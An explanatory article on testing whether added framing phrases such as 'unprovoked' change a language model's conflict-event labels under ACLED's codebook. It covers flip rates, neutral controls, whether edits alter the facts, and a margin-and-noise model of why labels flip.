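# Testing whether framing changes a language model's labels: counterfactual edits, flip rates and neutral controls

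## What is a framing test of a language-model classifier?

A framing test checks whether a language model that sorts texts into categories responds to what a text reports or to how it is worded. A researcher takes a text the model has already labelled, adds or swaps a phrase that colours the account, and runs the model again to see whether the label changes. The phrase should not change the reported events. The flip rate is the share of labels that change across many texts. Such tests matter most when the labels are used as data. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) ran a framing test on accounts of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon and reported flip rates as high as 66.7%, though that figure comes from only six trials of one phrase.

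### Turning reports into events

Event coding means turning accounts of political events into structured records of who did what to whom. Coders work from a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for doubtful cases. The most relevant codebook here is from ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), an organisation that records political violence and protest in every country. It has six event types: battles, violence against civilians, explosions and remote violence (bombs, shelling, air strikes), protests, riots, and strategic developments. Strategic developments are mostly non-violent events that are relevant to a conflict, such as peace talks, looting or the arrest of a leader.

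Take an invented report:

> Soldiers raided a suspected separatist camp outside the town on Monday and killed two men, a local official said.

Two of the six categories could apply to it. ACLED defines a battle as "a violent interaction between two organized armed groups". A battle need not involve any deaths, and a ground attack on a militant position counts as one. Violence against civilians means that an organised armed group inflicts violence on unarmed non-combatants. Where the victims' identity is in doubt, the event counts as violence against civilians under the codebook if they were unarmed and could neither defend themselves nor hit back. This applies even when soldiers execute a captured fighter or gunmen attack an off-duty soldier at home.

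The raid is a battle if the two men were armed separatists, and violence against civilians if they were farm workers or fighters who had already surrendered. We can't tell from the report which they were, so the raid is a close call, an event that the coding rules do not clearly place in one category. If the official had added that the men fired on the soldiers first, the raid would be a clear-cut battle.

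Neither definition depends on who started the violence or whether it was justified, and the codebook notes that calling an actor "state forces" implies no legitimacy. The role of intent is less clear. A short explainer from ACLED (2023) describes the armed group as "deliberately" inflicting violence on non-combatants, but the codebook's definition doesn't include that word. A coder who worked from the explainer would also have to judge intent.

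### How a model arrives at a label

A general-purpose language model can do the coding from a prompt, which consists of written instructions and the text to be coded. Muki and Owolabi's basic prompt gave the model the event description and the names of the six categories, each with a one-letter code, but no definitions or worked examples. The model had to reply with a letter, a confidence between 0 and 1, and six numbers adding up to 1, one per category. The prompt calls these six numbers "logits", a term that normally means the raw scores inside a network, but here the model writes them as text, like the rest of its answer.

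The missing definitions affect what a framing test can show. That prompt doesn't state that provocation is irrelevant, or that a captured fighter counts as a civilian victim. If the word "unprovoked" changes the model's answer, the model may be using "violence against civilians" in the everyday sense because it wasn't given ACLED's definition. Fuller instructions improved labelling in a test of a different coding scheme with 15 categories. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gave four open models only the category names, then added definitions, examples and rules for hard cases. Average macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weighs every category equally and penalises both missed and false labels, rose from 0.457 to 0.633.

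The other route is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on correctly labeled texts. Muki and Owolabi built AfroConfliBERT this way from 81,104 African events in ACLED's data. This type of classifier computes a raw score (a logit) for each category rather than generating text. It then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The category with the highest probability becomes the label.

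Suppose the raid report scores 2.0 for battle, 1.6 for violence against civilians and −1.0 for each of the other four types. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 53%, 36% and 3% each, so the label is "battle". Now suppose an added word raises the score for violence against civilians by 0.5, to 2.1, and leaves the other scores unchanged. The label changes to "violence against civilians". If the report had scored 6.0 for battle, the same word would not have changed the label.

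The two routes can overlap. Muki and Owolabi also fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama model on the same events. The resulting model, AfroConfliLLAMA, still writes out its answer as a prompted model does.

### Edits, flips and flip rates

A framing cue is a word or phrase that colours how a text presents an event. Muki and Owolabi's cues include "unprovoked", "brutally", "in self-defense" and "according to state media". Inserting one is a counterfactual edit, a controlled change to one feature of a text that tests what label the model would have given if only that feature had been different. A flip is a change in the predicted label between the original and the edited text, and the flip rate is the share of edited texts whose label flips.

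Ten invented cases show the calculation. The edit puts "Unprovoked," at the start of each report.

| Report | Label before | Label after | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers raided a suspected separatist camp and killed two men. | Battle | Violence against civilians | Yes |
| Separatists attacked an army post and the soldiers fired back. | Battle | Violence against civilians | Yes |
| Police opened fire on demonstrators in the market square. | Riot | Protest | Yes |
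| Rebels ambushed an army patrol on a forest road. | Battle | Battle | No |
| Gunmen shot a farmer in his field. | Violence against civilians | Violence against civilians | No |
| Militiamen kidnapped three traders on the highway. | Violence against civilians | Violence against civilians | No |
| Soldiers beat a motorcycle driver at a checkpoint. | Violence against civilians | Violence against civilians | No |
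| The air force bombed a village. | Explosions/remote violence | Explosions/remote violence | No |
| Rebels shelled a market. | Explosions/remote violence | Explosions/remote violence | No |
| A mob beat a man whom it accused of theft. | Riot | Riot | No |

Three of the ten labels changed, so the flip rate is 30%. This rate applies only to this cue, this model and these ten texts, and a different mix of reports could easily double or halve it. It also doesn't measure accuracy. A flip may make a correct label wrong or a wrong label correct, and a useless classifier that always answered "battle" would have a flip rate of zero.

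### Earlier versions of the idea

Psychologists ran framing experiments on people long before researchers ran them on software. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked one group of people to choose between two responses to a disease outbreak. One would save 200 lives for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Most people chose the first. A second group read the same story with the outcomes worded as deaths, and most of them chose the gamble.

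Tversky and Kahneman needed two groups because a person who has read one version may recognise the other. A model can label both versions of a text in separate runs, with no memory of the first, so the two labels can be compared directly. Tversky and Kahneman's two wordings were certain to describe the same outcomes, since saving 200 people out of 600 means losing 400. There is no such guarantee when two versions of a text differ in a word like "unprovoked", which may change the events described as well as the framing.

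The direct precursors of the framing test in language technology date from 2020. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software that borrows from software engineering. Its invariance test makes a change that should not matter and counts how often the output changes. For example, swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines should not alter whether a program reads the tweet as positive or negative. Google's commercial service failed this test 20.8% of the time. CheckList also has directional tests, in which the change should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. When the testers added phrases such as "You are lame." to the tweets, the same service rated 34.6% of them noticeably more positive.

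Neither kind of test needs a correct label for the original text, because each compares two outputs. This makes them easy to run on many texts, and later work, such as *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), applies them to large language models. A framing test is in effect an invariance test whose edits are framing cues, and its flip rate is the same measure as CheckList's failure rate.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) tests whether models respond correctly to small expert edits that typically change the correct answer. For the raid report, such an edit might turn "killed two men" into "killed two men who had surrendered". Models that did well on ten standard datasets did markedly worse on the edited versions, by up to 25% in some cases. Muki and Owolabi cite this work as a precedent for edits that preserve the label,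 which is nearly the opposite of what it used. The two approaches complement each other, because a classifier that always answers "battle" passes every invariance test but fails the contrast set.

Gardner and colleagues also describe a limitation of their method that framing tests share. The method can reveal that a model's boundary between categories is wrong, but a good result cannot confirm that the boundary is right, because nobody can try every possible edit.

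### What a flip can mean

The three flips in the table look alike in the flip rate, yet they need not have the same cause.

In the market-square report, the edit may have changed the facts. ACLED codes a demonstration as a riot if the demonstrators are violent and as a protest if they are peaceful, even when police shoot at them. The original sentence doesn't say how the demonstrators behaved. "Unprovoked" suggests that they had done nothing, so a careful human coder might well change the label from riot to protest, and a model that did the same would be using new information.

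The evidence about the raid was already evenly balanced, so a slight change in framing could change the model's label, as it might change a human coder's. This is a decision-boundary effect. The decision boundary is the point at which a classifier switches from one category to another.

The changed label for the attack on the army post is harder to justify, because both sides were armed and both fired, which makes the event a battle whoever began it. But even this flip does not show that the word "unprovoked" has a particular effect, because some models are generally unstable and change their answers after almost any edit. When Ribeiro and colleagues replaced neutral words in airline tweets with other neutral words, the predictions of the five systems they tested, which dated from 2019 and 2020, changed in 9.4% to 16.2% of cases. Among the more recent models that He and colleagues tested,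 reversing the order of the codebook entries, with every name and definition intact, changed 21.2% of predictions on a set of 312 examples. Random sampling was switched off, so chance in the choice of words does not explain these changes. If changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" would also have flipped the label of the army-post report, there is no reason to attribute the flip to "unprovoked" in particular.

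The remaining explanation is that the cue itself swayed the model on a clear-cut event. This is called bias-related instability, and framing tests are designed to detect it. The explanation can apply only if the neutral change leaves the label the same. In the toy example, it accounts for at most one flip in ten texts, compared with an overall flip rate of 30%.

Muki and Owolabi argue that a high flip rate is "uninterpretable" unless the model's bias is separated from the ambiguity of the task, and that the same is true of a rate with no neutral edits to compare it with. Flips also call for different responses depending on their cause. A flip that follows a change in the facts needs no fix, while a close call may need a human reader or a more precise rule. A model whose labels change after any kind of edit is unreliable regardless of framing.

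### Who relies on the labels

ACLED publishes more than 375,000 events a year and says that governments, the United Nations, the World Bank, humanitarian organisations, news agencies and insurers trust its data. Its own researchers code the events, and it says that AI cannot replicate their work. Others are trying to do this work with AI. GDELT Cloud, for example, generates event records from clusters of news stories and publishes them under ACLED's categories, though it warns that its conflict coding is still in beta.

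Some uses of the data depend directly on a single label. The World Bank's *C BATTLES* entry describes variables, drawn from ACLED, that count the days each year with a battle within 10 kilometres of a health-survey site. If a coder labels the raid a battle, it can add a day to the count for a nearby site. If the coder labels it violence against civilians, it adds nothing, and the place would look slightly more peaceful in a study of how fighting affects children's health.

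Scattered errors do limited harm to totals. Suppose a country has 100 battles and 100 attacks on civilians in a year, and a model mislabels ten of each as the other. Twenty records are wrong, but the totals are still 100 and 100. If wording pushes the model in one direction only, so that it labels ten battles as attacks on civilians and makes no errors the other way, the totals become 90 and 110. And if newspapers in one province often use the word "unprovoked" while those in the next avoid it, the data will show a difference in how the war is fought that comes only from how journalists write.

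Mislabelling a killing of civilians as a battle is harder to notice than the opposite error. ACLED has a separate column for events in which civilians were the main or only target, and it leaves that column blank for battles. The deaths in a mislabelled killing therefore stay in the fatality count but don't appear in searches for violence against civilians. Muki and Owolabi argue that such errors favour perpetrators who control the flow of information, while the opposite errors cause false alarms.

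This is also a reason to take close calls more seriously than they do. They describe a flip on a close call as "expected and uninteresting", which is fair if the question is whether a model is biased, but less reassuring for someone counting events. Raids on suspected camps may be common in a conflict like Cameroon's, and if most accounts of them begin with the army's version, one habitual phrase could lead a model to label many doubtful cases the same way.

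## Does the added wording change the event?

Muki and Owolabi treat flips as a failing of the model because they believe their edits change only the tone of an account. They write that inserting single phrases can flip labels "without altering factual event content". But some of their edits do change that content, and a flip is clearly a mistake only when the edit does not.

### Eight kinds of edit

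The study edits reports in eight ways. The examples below come from the study and concern Cameroon, where the army is fighting English-speaking separatists in the west and the Islamist group Boko Haram in the far north. The last column shows how ACLED's rules apply to each example.

| Edit type | Original | Edit | Should the event type change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An armed group shot and killed a bike rider | "did not kill" | No. The death toll changes, but shooting a civilian is still violence against civilians. |
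| Legitimation (makes conduct look justified) | Military forces shot at protesters | adds "in self-defense" | Perhaps. It implies that the crowd attacked the soldiers, which would make the event a riot. |
| Delegitimation (makes conduct look unjustified) | An armed group shot and killed a bike rider | adds "Unprovoked," | No. An unarmed rider is a civilian either way. |
| Actor substitution | Boko Haram were repulsed by the military | "security forces" | No. Both terms mean state forces. |
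| Provenance (names a source) | An armed group shot and killed a bike rider | adds "According to state media," | No. The source goes in a separate column. |
| Intensity | An armed group shot and killed a bike rider | adds "brutally" | No. No event type depends on the degree of cruelty. |
| Decontextualization (removes the setting) | A killing beside a rice farm in Bamunka | "Location X" | No. The place goes in separate columns too. |
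| Action substitution | Military arrested opposition members | "detained" | Perhaps. A lawful arrest and an extrajudicial detention belong to different event types. |

Six of these eight edits should not change the label. But each edit is only one example of its type, and other edits of the same type can have a different effect.

Negating a verb can change the facts of an event without changing its correct label. ACLED counts attempts to harm civilians as violence against them, so "did not kill" changes the fatality count but not the label. But the study also negates "beat" and "arrested". If soldiers "did not beat" a driver, the report no longer describes any violence, and none of the six categories fits.

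Whether replacing an actor's name changes the event depends largely on how much the two names differ in meaning. Most of the replacements in the study's results are mild, such as "government troops" or "security personnel". But Muki and Owolabi illustrate their method by changing "Police" to "Unidentified Armed Group", which can change the event's category even though they describe it as preserving the event's mechanics. Under the codebook, a politically significant mass arrest by police is a strategic development if it follows the normal judicial process, but arrests by a non-state group count as abductions, which are violence against civilians.

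Verbs raise the same difficulty. "Executed" suggests that the victim was already a captive, so the killing would count as violence against civilians. "Engaged" suggests that both sides fought. Muki and Owolabi write that the word implies "formal military parity", which is close to ACLED's definition of a battle. If a model labels "soldiers engaged a group of men" as a battle, the label may therefore reflect what the sentence means.

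The delegitimising phrases also vary, though they look more like pure opinion. "Violating human rights" suggests that the victims were civilians or prisoners, whom soldiers had no right to harm. Adding it to the report of the raid on the suspected separatist camp would give a coder some reason to prefer the label violence against civilians. "Using excessive force" is close to the wording of ACLED's rules. ACLED records violence by law enforcement as an attack on civilians when it amounts to "severe government overreach", so the phrase could decide the label in a report of a police killing. In a report about a peaceful march, it would change only the sub-type, since "excessive force against protesters" is a kind of protest event.

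"Brutally" is the cue least likely to change the correct label. The study's other intensity marker, "violently", can change it. The word adds nothing to a report of a shooting, but under ACLED's rules students who "violently demonstrated" are rioters, while students who "demonstrated" are probably protesters.

### When a choice of words is evidence

Readers infer from "in self-defense" that a crowd threw stones, and from "violating human rights" that the dead were unarmed, though neither phrase states this. Psychologists who study framing have long asked whether such inferences are legitimate, and the answer affects how to judge a model that makes them.

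Two descriptions can be logically equivalent, so that one is true whenever the other is, and a listener can still learn different things from them, because the speaker chose one over the other. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) therefore argue that logical equivalence, the traditional standard, is not enough to show that people are irrational when two descriptions lead them to different choices. The descriptions must also be information equivalent, meaning that the speaker's choice between them gives the listener no grounds for an inference that bears on the decision.

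In a standard example of framing, people rate ground beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat", though the meat is the same. But "75% lean" also suggests that ground beef is usually less lean than this, and a shopper who takes that into account isn't making a mistake. A changed response is even easier to justify when "unprovoked" is added, because the word adds a claim about the event.

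There is some evidence that framing affects the more perceptive readers most. In an experiment from *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 597 American adults read a report on equal test results in mathematics. Half read that girls do just as well as boys, and half read that boys do just as well as girls. Both versions state that the groups are equal, but each suggests that the group named second sets the standard. A separate task measured how well participants could work out a writer's beliefs from sentences of this form. Those who judged the second-named group to be naturally better at mathematics scored 80% on this task on average, compared with 70% for the others. The gap is modest and the finding is a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that framing affects only careless readers.

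Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed how far such inferences can spread. They told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and randomly varied whether the text called it a democracy. Such surveys are meant to measure how a country's form of government affects support for attacking it. This works only if the word "democracy" changes respondents' beliefs about the country's government and not their other beliefs about the country.

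Calling the country a democracy also changed what readers assumed about its other features. Dafoe and colleagues asked about ten of these, including wealth, religion, oil reserves and alliances. When the text contained little else about the country, the two groups gave different answers on all ten. People who read "democracy" were more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and Christian ally of the United States. Dafoe and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which readers know roughly which features go together in real countries and update their beliefs accordingly. Any difference in support for war might then come from the imagined alliance and have little to do with democracy.

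A framing test has the same weakness. A researcher who adds "unprovoked" wants to change only the tone, but a reader who knows how journalists use the word may also change their mind about who the victims were.

### The coder's reply

One reply to the argument from evidence is that a coder, unlike an ordinary reader, should apply the rules to the acts a report describes and ignore what the reporter thinks of them.

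Several features of ACLED's design support this. The order of two fighting groups in a record doesn't show which one attacked. Labelling a demonstration violent doesn't mean that the demonstrators started the violence. "Terrorist" and "insurgent" aren't actor types. The codebook also warns that armed groups, and occasionally the media, manipulate death tolls for political purposes. Coders who let a reporter's verdict influence the label would bring back the judgements that these rules keep out.

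It is also reasonable to expect this of a reader. In the mathematics experiment, 71% of participants named the sentences comparing girls and boys as an influence on their answer, and the framing affected them less. Of these participants, 51% judged boys to be naturally better when the text named boys second, compared with 29% when it named girls second. For the other participants, the figures were 77% and 35%. A second experiment also included groups with no stereotype attached, such as people from Montana and Wyoming, and the difference appeared only where there was a stereotype to reject. Holmes and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily accept what they infer. Participants in the first experiment had a reason to resist the hint, and a codebook can also give a coder a reason to resist it.

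The reply is weaker where the rules require a judgment. Nobody can decide from physical acts alone whether overreach was "severe" or whether an arrest followed the normal judicial process. The reply also doesn't help much when the report leaves out the decisive fact. For example, someone has to decide whether the two men at the camp were armed, with only the reporter's wording to go on.

### The case of "unprovoked"

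The codebook's examples of battles include ambushes of on-duty soldiers, who have often done nothing to the attackers that day. So a coder should ignore the word "unprovoked" in a report that rebels ambushed an army patrol.

The raid is a harder case, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a reader thinks it 60% likely that the two dead men were armed fighters and 40% likely that they were unarmed. Suppose also that reporters use "unprovoked" in 2% of stories about raids on fighters and in 6% of stories about raids on unarmed people. The word is then three times as likely to appear if the men were unarmed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, therefore multiplies the odds that they were unarmed by three, from 40:60 to 120:60, which is a probability of 67%. Adding the word changes the more likely label from battle to violence against civilians.

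The same factor has almost no effect in the case of the ambush. If the chance that the soldiers were unarmed and defenceless was 1%, "unprovoked" raises it to about 3%. A reader who gives the word sensible weight as evidence should therefore change some labels on borderline events and hardly any on clear-cut ones. So neither side of the dispute can defend a flip on a report like the one about the ambush.

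Even on close calls, the evidence is fragile because the factor of three depends on who is writing. A human rights group may use "unprovoked" mostly for attacks on civilians, while an army spokesman may use it for every rebel attack on a barracks, so that his use of the word is, if anything, evidence of a battle. A model that has learned one average meaning from many news reports will misjudge both. Provenance cues such as "according to state media" are also relevant, because they give a reader grounds to doubt a claim that the dead men were armed, even though they don't indicate whether the men were.

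In a framing test, the added word comes from the researcher rather than a reporter, so it carries no information about what happened in Cameroon. But nothing in the text indicates this. Dafoe and colleagues make the same point about their respondents, who may still draw inferences from a randomly assigned detail if they believe it reflects the world. A flip can therefore be a reasonable response to the text and still give the wrong label for the event.

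The coder's reply seems the better policy for producing data when the report states the decisive acts. If the report omits them, a coder who follows the word "unprovoked" is making a reasonable guess, but a note that the case is uncertain would be more useful than either label.

### One frame, many wordings

Even if a phrase implied nothing about the facts, it would still be unclear what a flip rate measured, for a reason familiar from medical statistics.

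A treatment has a single, well-defined effect only if the way people receive it doesn't change the outcome. Statisticians call this assumption treatment variation irrelevance, and it often fails. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of how starting to breastfeed affects a baby's weight at three months. Some mothers stop within weeks, some add formula, and some feed breast milk from a bottle. All of these count as "starting breastfeeding", but there is no reason to expect them to lead to the same weight.

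Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to edited prompts in *Compared to What?*. A researcher has to choose particular words to add a frame to a text, so every edit is a compound treatment that combines the intended change with the effects of its wording. For example, adding "Unprovoked," to the start of a report condemns the attack, but it also gives the sentence a new opening and an extra comma, and makes it sound more like a newspaper. If the label flips, any of these changes could be the cause. Adding "violating human rights" to the end of the sentence instead would express much the same disapproval with different side effects.

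The effect of a frame therefore has no single value, because it depends on how often a study uses each phrase. If phrase 1 flips a share p₁ of labels and makes up a share w₁ of the trials, and phrase 2 has shares p₂ and w₂, the flip rate for the whole frame is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂. Suppose a study of delegitimising language uses two phrases, "unprovoked", which flips 10% of labels, and "violating human rights", which flips 40%. If it uses them equally often, it will correctly report a flip rate of 25%. If it uses "unprovoked" 19 times as often as the other phrase, it will correctly report 11.5%.

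Real studies can be just as lopsided. Muki and Owolabi's Cameroon data has 114 trials of "using excessive force" and only six of "violating human rights", so their overall delegitimation figure for Cameroon is very weak evidence about the second phrase.

VanderWeele and Hernán showed what researchers can still estimate when a treatment has several versions. For example, researchers can fix in advance how often each version occurs and estimate the effect of that mixture. VanderWeele and Hernán also describe settings in which ignoring the versions does no harm. Drawing on their work, Yang and colleagues list three approaches for text. A researcher can specify the edit so precisely that the remaining versions no longer differ in effect, vary the wording and show that the result remains stable, or establish conditions under which an average over the versions is meaningful. Yang and colleagues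 use a form of the third approach and compare the edit with a harmless rewording of the same text.

A framing test is still meaningful. The edit is definite, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and so is the share of labels that flip when "Unprovoked," is added to the front of a given set of reports. Someone worried about how often one newspaper uses the word needs that number. It is harder to justify generalising from this one word to "delegitimising language", or from there to a model's attitude towards armies and rebels.

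### A test for each edit

Before counting a flip as an error, a researcher needs to establish that the edit should not have changed the label. The methods of Dafoe and colleagues suggest a way to check this for each report.

1. List the facts that decide the category. For the raid, the question is whether the two men were armed or able to fight back. For a demonstration, it is whether the crowd was violent, and for an arrest, who made it and whether it was lawful.
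2. Find out whether the edit changes what readers believe about those facts. Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo questions, which ask about things that the edit is not supposed to affect. One group reads the original and another reads the edited version, and both answer a question such as "Were the men armed?" If the answers differ clearly, the edit has changed more than the tone.
3. If they differ, state the missing fact in both versions and ask again. The second round is necessary. When Dafoe and colleagues added details about the country's trade and alliances, the gap in beliefs on those subjects narrowed but hardly ever closed, and large gaps remained on religion, oil and other matters that the text didn't mention. Telling people to treat the country as an abstract case made no difference.
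4. Ask coders who know the codebook to label the two versions separately, without showing any of them the pair. If they choose the same category for both, the model should too.

"Brutally killed a bike rider" should pass easily. "Military forces shot at protesters in self-defense" will probably fail at the second step, because readers will suppose that the protesters attacked. The researcher can fix this by stating in both versions that the crowd had thrown stones at the soldiers. The event is then a riot with or without "in self-defense", and a flip would be hard to justify. "Detained" needs a similar fix, such as adding to both versions that the prisoners appeared in court the next day.

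The verdict applies only to one pair of texts, not to every use of the phrase, as the "violently" example showed. Trying two or three wordings of the same frame on each report also gives some protection against the compound-treatment problem, because it can reveal when a result depends on one phrase. Researchers can use pairs that fail and can't be repaired to check that the model's label changes when it should.

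## What makes a label flip?

An edit can change the model's label even when the correct label stays the same. How often this happens depends on how strongly the model favoured its first label, how strongly the cue favours another, and how much any rewording changes the scores. A simple formula combines these three factors and shows how the same cue can produce a flip rate of 16% on one set of reports and 36% on another. It also shows how a model unaffected by the cue can have a higher flip rate than a model that is affected.

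### Margin, push and noise

The margin, *m*, measures how strongly a model favours its chosen label over the second most likely one. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, also called the log-odds. For a classifier that computes raw scores, the margin equals the difference between the two highest scores, because softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the same sum. The raid report, with scores of 2.0 for battle and 1.6 for violence against civilians, had a margin of 0.4. A margin of 0.5 means odds of about 1.6 to 1, and a margin of 3 means about 20 to 1. If all other labels have negligible probability, these odds correspond to 62% against 38% and 95% against 5%.

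A framing cue shifts the log-odds towards the rival by an amount *c*. In the raid example, *c* was 0.5, enough to overturn a lead of 0.4. That example left out noise, the small movement in the scores that any rewording can cause. The formula treats noise as a random draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero with standard deviation *s*, so about two-thirds of draws fall between −*s* and +*s*.

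After the edit, the margin is *m* − *c* + *sZ*, where *Z* is a random draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The label flips if the new margin is below zero, which happens when *Z* is less than (*c* − *m*)/*s*. Statisticians write Φ(*x*) for the probability that such a draw falls below *x*, so

P(flip) = Φ((*c* − *m*)/*s*).

Φ(0) is 50%, so a cue that exactly cancels the margin flips the label half the time. Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−1) is 16%. For a neutral edit, *c* is zero and the flip probability is Φ(−*m*/*s*). Without noise, the label would flip for every event with a margin below *c* and for no others.

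The formula assumes that only two labels compete and that the cue shifts every event's score by the same amount. It also assumes that the noise is symmetric, with the same spread for every event, and that a neutral edit disturbs the scores as much as a framing edit does. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real classifiers, but the simple case is enough to show the problem with flip rates.

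### One cue, two flip rates

This example compares an event on which the model is uncertain with one on which it is nearly certain, with the noise and the push both set to 1 (*s* = 1, *c* = 1).

| Margin | Flip probability, neutral edit (*c* = 0) | Flip probability, framing cue (*c* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Φ(−0.5) = 31% | Φ(0.5) = 69% |
| 3 | Φ(−3) = 0.1% | Φ(−2) = 2.3% |

The cue reduces the margin by the same amount in both rows, but it raises the first event's flip probability by 38 percentage points and the second's by only about two.

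Suppose that a fifth of the events in a test have a margin of 0.5 and the rest have a margin of 3. The framing flip rate is 0.2 × 69% + 0.8 × 2.3%, or about 16%. If half the events have the small margin, it is about 36%. A researcher who tested one classifier on reports from two countries could get these figures and conclude that framing affects it more than twice as much in one country. The only difference would be that more of that country's reports had the small margin.

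The overall flip rate also depends on the mix of original labels. "Unprovoked" pushes the model towards violence against civilians, so it reinforces that label where the model has already chosen it. For those events *c* is −1, and at a margin of 0.5 the flip probability is Φ(−1.5), or 7%, compared with 31% for a neutral edit. If a set were half battles and half attacks on civilians, all with a margin of 0.5, the overall rate would be 38%. That is only seven points above the rate for a neutral edit, even though the cue affects every event.

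### Why raw flip rates cannot rank models

Suppose the cue has no effect on a second classifier (*c* = 0), but its scores are much noisier (*s* = 3). It flips 43% of events with a margin of 0.5 and 16% of those with a margin of 3. On the first mix of reports, with a fifth at the small margin, its flip rate is about 21%. A ranking by flip rate would therefore list it as more susceptible to framing than the classifier with a 16% flip rate, even though framing has no effect on it. If *s* were 2.3, the two classifiers would have the same flip rate.

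Testing both classifiers on the same reports doesn't solve this, because a margin depends on the model as well as the text. One model may score two labels almost equally on a report that another model labels with near certainty. The flip rate depends on the strength of the cue, the noise and the spread of margins, so many combinations of the three give the same rate.

The flip rate can also miss a strong effect entirely. Yang and colleagues point out that it doesn't change when the probability of an answer falls from 95% to 85%. That is a shift of 1.2 in log-odds, larger than the cue's effect in the example above, and only a measure based on probabilities would detect it.

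Ranking models by flip rate can be misleading. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five language models sort descriptions of emergency patients into five levels of urgency, then swapped each patient's gender and first name. Flip rates ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate, but its changes were nearly balanced. It rated the female version less urgent in about 92 pairs for every 100 in which it rated the male version less urgent. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped less often, but it rated the female version less urgent more than twice as often as the male one. A hospital that chose between these two by flip rate would have picked DeepSeek-V3.1, which put women at a disadvantage. Neither the balance nor the flip rate shows whether Nemotron was merely noisy, since it could favour men for some complaints and women for others.

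### Flips with no edit at all

A language model can give the same text two different labels. The most obvious reason is that it usually picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, in proportion to its probability. The temperature, *T*, controls how random the choice is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which the model divides each token's score by *T* before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. High temperatures make the probabilities more even. At a temperature of zero, by convention, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

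With two labels, the chance of drawing the less likely one is 1/(1 + *e*^(*m*/*T*)). At a temperature of 1, this is 38% for a margin of 0.5 and 5% for a margin of 3, so two runs on the same text disagree 47% and 9% of the time. On the first mix of reports, this gives a flip rate of 17% without any edits, slightly more than the cue produced in the worked example. A majority vote over repeated runs helps least when the margin is small, which is also when runs disagree most. With five runs, the less likely label still wins 28% of the time at a margin of 0.5, compared with 0.1% at a margin of 3. Classifiers such as AfroConfliBERT avoid the problem because they take the highest-scoring label.

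Real models vary widely in how consistently they label the same text. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label whether 3,000 tweets were offensive or hateful, three times each, at a temperature of 1. They measured agreement between runs with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median kappa was 0.91, but for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, kappa ranged from 0.19 to 0.80 depending on how the researchers set out the task.

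The same prompt can get different labels even at a temperature of zero or with a fixed seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. A seed controls only the randomness of sampling, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes from variation in the arithmetic. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up and orders its sums, as LMSYS (2025) explains in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*. The batch size changes from moment to moment with the server's load, and the user can't see either. Willison (2025) quotes the research company Thinking Machines Lab, which traced most of the unpredictability of hosted models to these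 changes in batch size.

These differences are tiny, but they can reverse a near-tie. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show one run that gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the two answers differed from that token on.

The effect grows with the length of a model's output. Yuan and colleagues ran a model that reasons at length before it answers on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, always with greedy decoding. Its accuracy on competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of nine percentage points with a common 16-bit number format, and did not vary with 32-bit numbers. A classifier that replies with one letter has far fewer chances to diverge, and the rates of change measured in labelling tasks are mostly small.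 Young and Matthews found a rate of 0.4% between identical runs for Gemini-3-Flash. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), which used a language model to judge research questions at a temperature of zero, found that 3% to 7% of labels changed when the run was repeated.

Rewording the instructions usually changes more labels than rerunning the same prompt. In *Historical Backtesting*, kappa was between 0.90 and 0.95 for identical reruns and about 0.7 after an equivalent rewrite of the prompt. Reiter and colleagues saw the median fall from 0.91 to 0.76 when they changed the task design, for example by showing the model six tweets at once. Asking for a confidence score raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points, and Muki and Owolabi's basic prompt also asks for one. Rerunning the same text therefore measures only part of the noise that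 an edit introduces, and a model that gives the same labels on every rerun may still have a large *s*.

### Do small margins flip more often?

The formula predicts that flips should be concentrated where the margin is small. Recent experiments mostly bear this out, for several kinds of disturbance.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, studied the effect of rounding by comparing the next token a small model preferred when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 points, all of them among the 4.3% of points with a margin below 0.05. Repeating the solo run did not change any of the preferred tokens.

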